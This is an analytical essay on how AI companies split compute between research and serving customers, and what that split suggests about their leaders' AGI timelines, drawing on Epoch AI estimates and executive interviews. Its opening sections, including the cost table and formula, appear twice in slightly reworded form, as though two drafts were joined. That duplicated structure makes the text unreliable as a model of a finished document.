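# What AI companies' division of compute between research and customers says about when they expect AGI

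## What AI companies use compute for, and how the division is measured

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, depend on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The industry calls the capacity of these chips compute. A company uses part of its compute to make new models and part to run finished ones for paying customers and free chatbot users. The same chips can do either job.

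An AI company's total compute is hard to change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry. Anthropic typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. It can also buy compute at short notice, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion doing so, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. For the most part, then, chip time used to serve customers is not available to researchers.

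People study how AI companies divide their compute to learn what the companies' leaders believe about AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though the companies' own definitions vary. A timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive, and someone with a short timeline expects it within a few years. A company can make public statements about timelines without spending anything, and one that is raising money may have its own reasons to make them. Economists who distrust what people say they want look at what they buy instead. They call this revealed preference, which means inferring what someone believes or wants from costly choices.

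A company whose leaders expect AGI within a few years should care more about reaching it than about this year's subscription revenue, so it should give researchers most of its compute. If it uses a large share to serve customers, its leaders may not expect AGI so soon.

### Six jobs for one chip

A researcher might use an Nvidia H100, a chip that rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, along with a few hundred others to test a change to the training method on a small model. Many such experiments produce nothing useful, and the chip is sometimes idle because jobs crash or wait for one another. The following week, the same chip might produce synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes to train a later one.

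Then it might be used in a final training run, the single run that produces a released model. These runs use many chips for months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

Once the model is released, the chip can run it for users, such as a programmer whose employer pays by the token (a small piece of text, the usual unit of billing) or a student on a free plan. The computation is the same in both cases, but only the programmer's use brings in money. The chip might also run the model for the company's own researchers as an agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, such as writing code for upcoming experiments.

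A chip can do different jobs at different times of day. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a source familiar with the matter said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. A company that does this divides its compute differently in the afternoon than at night, so any published figure is an average over both.

The six jobs do not divide into training and inference (running a trained model to produce output), although newspapers usually describe the division that way. Writing synthetic data and running the researchers' agent are both inference, but neither serves a customer. A final training run also contains a good deal of inference, because modern runs include reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did.

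The argument about beliefs depends on who benefits from a chip's time. R&D compute is all the compute used to make new models, which covers experiments, data generation, training runs and the agents that help researchers. Serving compute is inference for customers, whether or not they pay. The R&D share is R&D compute divided by the sum of the two. Some work falls outside both, such as an agent that handles the company's own invoices, and outsiders rarely learn where a company counts it.

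### Final training runs and the rest of R&D

The word "training" also causes confusion, because estimates of what it cost to train a famous model usually cover only the final run, a small part of R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI, compares spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

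| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out.

For the two Chinese companies, the spending totals come from the listing documents. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model, worked out how many chip-hours that would take, and priced the hours:

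cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for most training and much less for reinforcement learning, for which their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, a training run of 10^25 operations on chips that can do about 10^15 a second would cost roughly $22 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, $12 million at 35% and $1.50, and $56 million at 15% and $3. They ran 50,000 random draws to carry this uncertainty through to the final shares. They also compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since companies spend the money some months before a model appears.

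The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only compute bought from outside providers and omits its own hardware, so the true share of its final runs is probably below 12.3%.

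OpenAI's total is the least certain of the three because it comes from journalists' reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. Those documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI booked the cost in yearly instalments. Epoch AI assumed two instalments, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. With three instalments, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 imply anything from $130 million to $1.2 billion. But even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so I don't expect better data to overturn the main finding.

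## What AI companies use compute for, and how the division is measured

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, depend on many specialised chips in data centres. Compute is the industry's term for the capacity of these chips. A company uses part of its compute to make new models and part to run finished ones for paying customers and free chatbot users, and the same chips can do either job.

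A company's total compute is hard to change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that Anthropic typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The company can buy more at short notice, and spent $5 billion doing so in the third quarter of 2026, but at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. So for the most part, chip time used to serve customers is unavailable to researchers.

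The division interests people who want to know what the leaders of these companies believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though the companies' own definitions vary. A timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive, and someone with a short timeline expects it within a few years. Companies can make public statements about timelines without giving anything up, and a company that is raising money may have its own reasons to make them. Economists who distrust what people say they want look at what they buy instead. They call this revealed preference, which means inferring what someone believes or wants from choices that require giving something up.

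A company whose leaders expect AGI within a few years should care more about reaching it than about this year's subscriptions, so it should give its researchers most of its compute. If it gives a large share to customers, perhaps its leaders do not expect AGI so soon.

### Six jobs for one chip

A researcher might use an Nvidia H100, a chip that rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, along with a few hundred others to test a change to the training method on a small model. Many such experiments lead nowhere, and the chip sits idle some of the time while jobs crash or wait for one another. The following week, the same chip might produce synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes for a later model to learn from.

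A chip might then join a final training run, the single run that produces a released model. These runs occupy many chips for months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

Once the model is released, the chip can run it for users. It might answer questions from a programmer whose employer pays by the token (a small piece of text, the usual unit of billing), or from a student on a free plan. The computation is the same for both, but only the programmer's use brings in money. The company's own researchers might also use the chip to run the model as an agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, such as writing the code for their next experiments.

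A company can use the same chip for different jobs over the course of a day. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a source familiar with the matter said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. A company that does this divides its compute differently at peak and off-peak hours, and any published figure is an average over both.

The six jobs do not sort neatly into training and inference, though the division is often described that way. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Writing synthetic data and the work of the researchers' agent are both inference, but neither serves a customer. Even a final training run can contain a good deal of inference, because many runs include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did.

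The argument about beliefs depends on who benefits from the chip's time. R&D compute is all the compute used to make new models, including experiments, data generation, training runs and the agents that help researchers. Serving compute is inference for customers, whether or not they pay. The R&D share is R&D compute divided by the sum of R&D and serving compute. Some work falls outside both, such as an agent that handles the company's own invoices, and outsiders rarely learn where a company counts it.

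### Final training runs and the rest of R&D

The word "training" also causes confusion, because estimates of what it cost to train a famous model often cover only the final run, which is a small part of R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

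| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out.

For the two Chinese companies, the spending totals come from the listing documents. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model, worked out how many chip-hours that would take, and priced the hours:

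cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for most training and much less for reinforcement learning, where their main text has 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimated cost of a training run depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose a model took 10^25 operations on chips that can do about 10^15 a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run cost roughly $22 million. At 35% and $1.50 it cost $12 million, and at 15% and $3 it cost $56 million. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 random draws to carry this uncertainty through to the final shares. They also compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since companies spend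 the money some months before a model appears.

The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% is a lower bound, because the research spending on Hailuo stays in the total. Z.ai's R&D figure includes compute bought from outside providers but not its own hardware, so the true share for its final runs is probably below 12.3%.

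OpenAI's total is the least certain of the three because it comes from press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024. Those documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI booked the cost in yearly instalments. Epoch AI assumed two instalments, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. With three instalments, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%. The cost of the final run is also uncertain, since multiplying Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 gives anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. But even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so better data would probably change the percentage but not the main finding.

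These are all shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs would have a somewhat larger share if compute were measured by operations performed.

Denain and Wu also asked why the three companies differ. A company behind the leaders can copy what already works and skip much of the experimenting, which should leave more of its R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude models to learn from. Z.ai is also a follower, but its split of R&D compute looks more like OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

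The compute used in a company's final training runs can be a poor measure of its commitment to research. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Money, electric power and H100-equivalents

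A company can measure directly how it divides its compute, and Anthropic has begun to publish some of the results. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), but this figure doesn't show how much of the company's total compute went to R&D. Outsiders mostly estimate that share from indirect measures, which can give different results for the same fleet.

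Money is the most common measure of how companies divide their compute, because journalists and investors see budgets. Its weakness is that prices change. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a company that signed its contracts before the rise pays less for the same amount of compute than one that signed after.

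Measuring compute by electric power, in gigawatts, avoids the problem of prices, and OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity this way. But newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so power can understate growth in compute. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity more than quadrupled.

H100-equivalents adjust for differences in chip performance. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Companies seldom publish exact chip counts, so Epoch AI often infers them from power or spending, with wide margins of error.

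Counting H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic speed also misses other differences between chips. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links to memory and to other chips, so it counts as a full H100-equivalent but gets less done. Serving customers depends heavily on these links. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. A company could therefore serve far more customers without much change in its H100-equivalents.

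The measured split of compute between research and customers can depend on whether it is counted in H100 equivalents, power or rental cost. Suppose a company gives its researchers 100,000 new chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, drawing 2 kilowatts and renting for $4 an hour. It serves its customers on 200,000 old H100s, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts and renting for $2 an hour. Research then gets 56% of the compute measured in H100 equivalents, 42% measured by power and 50% measured by rental cost.

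| Measure | R&D | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | 33% |
| Electric power | 200 megawatts | 280 megawatts | 42% |
| Rent per hour | $400,000 | $400,000 | 50% |
| H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 200,000 | 56% |

If the rent on the old chips drops to $1 an hour when the contract is renewed, the R&D share measured in money rises from 50% to 67%, even though the company is using every chip for the same work as before. If the company served customers on its newest chips instead, the errors would be in the opposite direction.

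Inferring what a company's leaders expect from how they divide compute requires estimating what they gave up, which is roughly what the research chips would have earned from customers. The chips' value at current rental prices is probably the closest measure of this. H100-equivalents are a better guide to how much research the company can do.

The measured split also depends on whose chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and estimates of OpenAI's compute usually leave this out. Epoch AI guesses that including it would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%, all of it for serving customers. If a company split its own fleet evenly between R&D and serving, a 25% addition of this kind would lower its R&D share from 50% to 40%, and a 50% addition would lower it to 33%. Whether to include such compute is debatable, because OpenAI takes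 some of the revenue but does not control the chips.

### What an accounting line contains

The "research and development" line in a company's audited accounts does not measure R&D compute, because accounting rules also put other costs there, such as the pay of researchers and engineers. Suppose a company reports $10 billion of research and development, of which $3 billion is salaries and the rest is compute, and spends $7 billion on compute to serve customers. Dividing 10 by 17 gives an R&D share of 59%, but the compute is split evenly, with $7 billion for each use. Salaries are too large to ignore in practice. Working from Z.ai's listing documents, Epoch AI found that the company spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI had to piece together Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports, and could not separate staff from other costs.

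The line can also leave out compute. A company that rents cloud services records the expense as the capacity becomes available. If it leases or buys the machines, it spreads the cost over the years of their use, so a year's accounts show only part of it. For example, the $1 billion of research compute in OpenAI's 2024 accounts may have represented $2 billion of spending. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic is now moving from cloud services towards direct leases, including $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. Its reported costs will therefore not be directly comparable from one year to the next, even where the chips do the same work. The filing also does not state how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use, so outsiders cannot work out from the dollar figures how many chips are running.

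## The argument that a company expecting AGI soon should favour research over customers

Even if outsiders knew exactly what share of its compute a company uses for R&D, they could infer what its leaders expect only by assuming something about how a company that expects AGI soon would behave. People who have made this kind of argument in public have mostly based it on products and advertising rather than compute.

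The computer scientist Cal Newport made this argument in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, published in October 2025, just after OpenAI released Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and watching other people's. He wrote that a company expecting its technology to run large parts of the economy soon would not be trying to make money from ads next to fake videos of historical figures. He concluded that OpenAI had found its models too weak to transform the world all at once, whatever it had hoped when raising money.

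Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reasoned the same way in January 2026 about OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, an interview recorded at Davos, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz repeated a social media joke that anyone whose business model is advertising must be nowhere near AGI. Hassabis answered that "actions speak louder than words" and asked, if AGI were around the corner, "why would you bother with ads then?" He thinks AGI is 5 to 10 years away, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), while his counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic have said it could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He also competes with both companies, so he has a reason to doubt their forecasts publicly.

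Ads are weak evidence about timelines, because showing them uses almost no compute. A company that already serves free users can earn more by adding ads without taking chips from its researchers. Serving those users does take chips, so the argument is stronger when it is based on how the company divides its compute than when it is based on ads.

Another version of the argument is that a company with AGI might earn more by using it than by selling access to it. A model that could do most intellectual work as well as skilled people could trade shares or design drugs for its owner. The case is clearest in trading, where a way of predicting prices loses value as more firms adopt it. But the company would need its own traders, licences and data, and would be competing with firms that have spent decades acquiring them. This objection doesn't apply to AI research, because an AI company already has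 the staff and data for it. The choice between selling the model and using it is then a choice about how to divide compute between customers and research.

### The five premises

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Compute is scarce, and the company can move it between research and customers.
2. More R&D compute would bring AGI sooner, or make this company likelier to reach it first.
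3. Reaching AGI first is worth far more to the company than the revenue it would give up.
4. The company can survive without that revenue, for example on investors' money.
5. The people who divide the compute act on their own timelines.

If all five premises hold, a company whose leaders expect AGI within a few years will give research most of its compute, so the leaders of a company that uses half its chips for customers must expect AGI later. But an outsider could equally conclude that those leaders do expect AGI soon and that one of the premises is false, so the inference is only as strong as the weakest premise.

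### Whether compute is scarce

Executives at the AI companies describe compute as scarce. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reported that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch features and invest in research. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google could not serve all the demand for its new coding tool. These executives have chips to finance and products to promote, so they benefit from talking about overwhelming demand. It is better evidence that their companies have also given things up. Anthropic capped its customers' usage at peak hours. OpenAI cancelled Sora, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman explained the decision partly by saying "we're so compute bottlenecked".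 Anyone who found Newport's reading of Sora's launch persuasive should probably count its cancellation as evidence the other way.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, gives an outside estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could produce. They imagined all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. For each rack of 72 chips, they calculated the time needed for the arithmetic and the time needed to move data in and out of memory. The two can mostly happen at once, so the slower one sets the speed. Emberson and Sevilla then corrected the result using 111 measured runs of an earlier version of the model.

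The number of tokens these chips could produce depends heavily on the length of the requests. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to what an agent needs to work through a large codebase, they could produce only 500 million. Either way, capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

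Nobody measures the demand for tokens directly. Emberson and Sevilla estimated its growth from the number of tokens that Google processes and an outside estimate of the total for all providers, both of which were growing about tenfold a year. If the growth rates of demand and capacity held, demand would grow by a factor of 2.9 a year relative to capacity. Even if demand started at a tenth of capacity, it would catch up in a little over two years.

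The shortage was still partly a forecast when Emberson and Sevilla published in May 2026. By their figures, the Nvidia chips alone could have handled every token then in use worldwide, at least for short and medium requests. A count of tokens also treats one from a small model the same as one from a large model. If much of the growth came from small models, demand for compute was growing less than tenfold a year. Supply was already tighter for long requests. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper end is eight times what the chips could produce on the longest requests. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

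Even in a worldwide shortage, a company that wants more chips for research can outbid others for them instead of taking them from its customers. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading AI companies, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have used their revenue and funding to add compute faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Over several years, then, the choice between research and customers is partly a choice about how much money to raise. Over a few months, a company has little time to add chips, so using more for research mostly means leaving fewer for customers.

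### How easily companies can move compute

The premise also requires that a chip serving customers could be used for research instead. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents have different chip, network and power requirements. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, but Brockman told Stratechery that the company still needs Nvidia for its training computers. If OpenAI comes to serve most customers on Jalapeño, it will not be able to turn those chips into a large training cluster whenever its leaders change their minds about AGI.

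Specialised chips that can only run models could still do the many research jobs that are inference. They make it hard to move compute from customers to a final training run, but that run is a small part of R&D compute.

Timing also complicates the argument because, as Axios pointed out, companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Suppose a company orders 100 units of compute for next year and plans to use 60 for research and 40 for customers. The product does better than expected, and customers want 70. If the company serves them all, its R&D share falls from 60% to 30%, although nobody there has changed their mind about AGI. A defender of the argument can reply that the company could have raised prices or capped usage, so its leaders still chose customers over research. That reply is fair where the company is free to turn people away, but weaker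 where it has promised capacity to business customers or its leaders think that customers who leave during a shortage will not come back.

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives an unusually precise account of how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, moves compute between customers and research. The company says it served customers on the same H800 chips, and in the same number formats, that it used for training. During the day, when demand was high, it ran inference on all the nodes, each of which holds eight chips. At night it used fewer nodes for inference and gave the rest to research and training.

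DeepSeek reported that its inference service used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. So an average of about 51 nodes (410 chips), or around 18% of the peak serving fleet, were free for other work. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each chip, that is about $20,000 of chip time a day.

Companies can move chips from customers to research within hours when both use the same hardware, but outsiders can learn only so much from these shifts. Chips that are free only at night are useful for experiments that can stop and start, but much less so for a final training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. A company also gives up very little revenue by using them for research, whatever its leaders think about AGI, because few customers need them at that hour. The division at the busiest hour would be better evidence,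 since giving a chip to researchers then means making a customer wait or turning one away. Published figures are nearly always averages over months, so they rarely show this.

### What being first is worth

Suppose a company moves some compute from customers to research and loses revenue *R* as a result. The move raises its chance of reaching AGI first by Δp, and being first would be worth *V* to it. Ignoring any other benefits of the research, the move pays if

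Δp × V > R

If the company gives up $10 billion to raise its chance of being first by 5 percentage points, being first has to be worth more than $200 billion for the trade to make sense. People who make the argument usually think *V* is enormous, since AGI could do a large share of the world's paid work.

How much of that value the first company could keep depends on how long it stays ahead. If rivals catch up after four months and the lead is worthless from then on, the company has to make an extra $50 billion a month to reach $200 billion. If the lead lasts three years, it needs about $5.6 billion a month.

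Recent leads have been short. In the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards report that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on its index of capabilities. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Someone who expects this pattern to continue would give *V* a much lower value, and could expect AGI next year without wanting to give up much revenue to get there first.

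In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill describes how selling a model could even help a follower overtake the leader. If OpenAI sold a future GPT-8 that was good at AI research, another company could use it to develop GPT-9. The follower would then lead despite having spent far less on R&D, because it never had to develop the earlier models.

One response to Whitfill was that the leader could keep its best models for its own use, or limit how much outsiders can run them. That could protect the lead, and it would also cut serving compute, as the original argument predicts for a company with short timelines. The four-month gap may understate how long such a lead would last, because it comes from a period when the leaders sold their best models and followers could learn from the output, as Anthropic complained MiniMax had done. But secrecy would not stop rivals from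 making the same discoveries independently, or a thief from stealing the model.

How much a short lead matters also depends on what the leading company can do with it. Four months is little time to sell a product, but it might be a long time if the company's models were doing its research and improving their successors faster than rivals could follow. The objection that rivals will imitate the leader is therefore strong if a company expects to sell AGI in a competitive market, and much weaker if it expects a rapid chain of improvements inside the company.

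Brockman seems closer to the first group. At a conference in 2026 he suggested that if models keep improving fast and the leading companies stay roughly level, the company with the most compute will win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He also said that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. If he is right, a company should want customers, because they help pay for more compute, and a small lead in model quality matters less. Yet his timeline is about as short as possible. He told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now" and that most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around OpenAI's latest model. He has been raising money for data centres, so he has an interest in saying that compute decides the race. Still, his view is coherent, and a company that acted on it would expect AGI soon and still use a large share of its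 compute to serve customers.

Short timelines also raise *R*. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two (Fortune, 2026). Someone who believes that expects to have an extremely valuable product to sell very soon, and may want the chips, customers and sales staff in place beforehand. The best answer is that most of that revenue would come later, and would go to whichever companies had good enough models at the time. This gives a company a reason to put research ahead of today's customers, provided it can win the later ones quickly once the model is ready. A company that thinks customers are slow to switch would put today's customers first.

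Some leaders may see serving people as part of the company's purpose rather than a diversion from it. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026), Friar defended the ads by saying that OpenAI wants AGI to benefit everyone, including people who cannot pay for it. Her remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want, because a finance chief has obvious reasons to describe a new source of revenue this way. But if they do want AGI to benefit everyone, the compute that goes to free users reflects their aims as well as their timelines, and an outsider who sees only how compute is divided cannot separate the two.

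### Whose expectations the division follows

Revealed preference is easiest to apply to one person spending their own money. A large company sets its compute budget through negotiation among people who disagree, some of whom do not think in terms of AGI at all.

OpenAI had the most public disagreement of this kind. In November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned soon afterwards. According to the journalist Kara Swisher, whose account Fortune (2024) repeated, the company's turn towards business had split it, with Altman and Brockman on one side and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and the board member Helen Toner on the other. Brockman disputes this, and told Stratechery that the cause was interpersonal tension the company had failed to deal with, and that he saw no direct causal link to ChatGPT's success.

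Clearer evidence about compute came in May 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team the 20% of its compute it had promised. The team, led by Sutskever, worked on keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. Its researchers' beliefs about when such systems would arrive did not determine how many chips they got.

Google's division of compute could reflect the views of people outside its AI laboratory. Kantrowitz told Hassabis he had read that Google was telling advertisers to expect ads in its Gemini app in 2026, and Hassabis said only that there were no current plans. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said on an earnings call that the company had some ideas about the right way to do it. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that also runs a search engine, a video site and a cloud business, and its head cannot decide alone how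 many chips each gets. If ads come to Gemini, they will be poor evidence of what Hassabis thinks about AGI, even by the test he applied to OpenAI.

Investors also have a say, because they pay for much of the compute. In April 2026 Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen because of its heavy spending on compute, while Wall Street had welcomed Anthropic's restraint. Those reactions concerned how much compute to buy, not how to divide it. But investors who dislike high spending are also likely to ask what the compute used for research will earn, especially as a stock-market listing approaches.

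Suppose a chief executive who expects AGI in two years wants 80% of compute for research, the investors want 40%, and they settle on 60%. At another company, everyone expects AGI in six years and agrees on 60% from the start. The two companies have the same R&D share, so an outsider could not tell from it which chief executive expects AGI sooner.

A defender of the argument can answer that the compromise is still informative, because the division shows what the people with the power to decide chose to fund. Their expectations matter more for what the company will do than those of a researcher they overruled. A chief executive who was confident of AGI in two years might also refuse the compromise or look for more patient investors. This answer is reasonable for a company with a dominant founder, but less convincing for Google, where the people deciding about compute also have older businesses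 to protect.

Even a single decision-maker can be unsure what will happen and plan for several outcomes. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his job was to make sure Google DeepMind does well whether or not there is an AI bubble and whether or not it bursts. Fortune reported that he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Someone with that expectation has good reason to serve customers in case it does not arrive by then.

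The leaders also mean different things by AGI. Hassabis requires a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to produce a new theory in physics on the level of Einstein's, and he told Kantrowitz that current systems were nowhere near it. Altman has said that AI is already beginning to pass human level. Two executives could agree about what models will be able to do in 2028 and still give timelines several years apart. They presumably divide compute based on the abilities they expect rather than on what they call AGI, so a mismatch between a leader's stated timeline and the company's division of compute may be partly due to differing definitions.

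Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, is the closest thing to a company run on this argument. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed its plan of a "straight shot" to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling products along the way. According to Web Directions' *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of the interview, he argued that the company's research compute is substantial after accounting for how much of their compute larger companies use for inference and other operations. Sutskever controls the company's chips, so its R&D share reflects his beliefs more directly than OpenAI's reflects any one person's. But the company has no large customer base, so it gives up much less by choosing research than OpenAI would.

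## How a company divides compute when each use has diminishing returns

A company that moves compute from customers to research gains less with each move. Suppose its leaders are sure that AGI is close and value being first at $500 billion. Moving the first tenth of the company's compute might raise its chance of being first by 4 percentage points, worth $20 billion to them, and lose $3 billion from the customers who pay least. By the sixth tenth, the researchers have already run their most promising experiments, so the move might add only 1 point, worth $5 billion, and lose $12 billion from businesses. The leaders should stop before the sixth tenth, even though they are sure that AGI is close.

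Because each use of compute has diminishing returns, even a company that firmly expects AGI soon should usually keep some compute for customers. How much it should keep depends on how quickly the returns from each use fall.

### Amodei's case for an even split

In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company planned to make a profit instead of putting that money into more research. Amodei had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, yet Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028.

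Amodei answered with a toy model and stressed that the numbers were not Anthropic's. In it, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for customers. The customers' half brings in $150 billion of revenue, leaving $50 billion after all compute costs. He used "training" and "research" interchangeably, so his training half seems to correspond to R&D compute.

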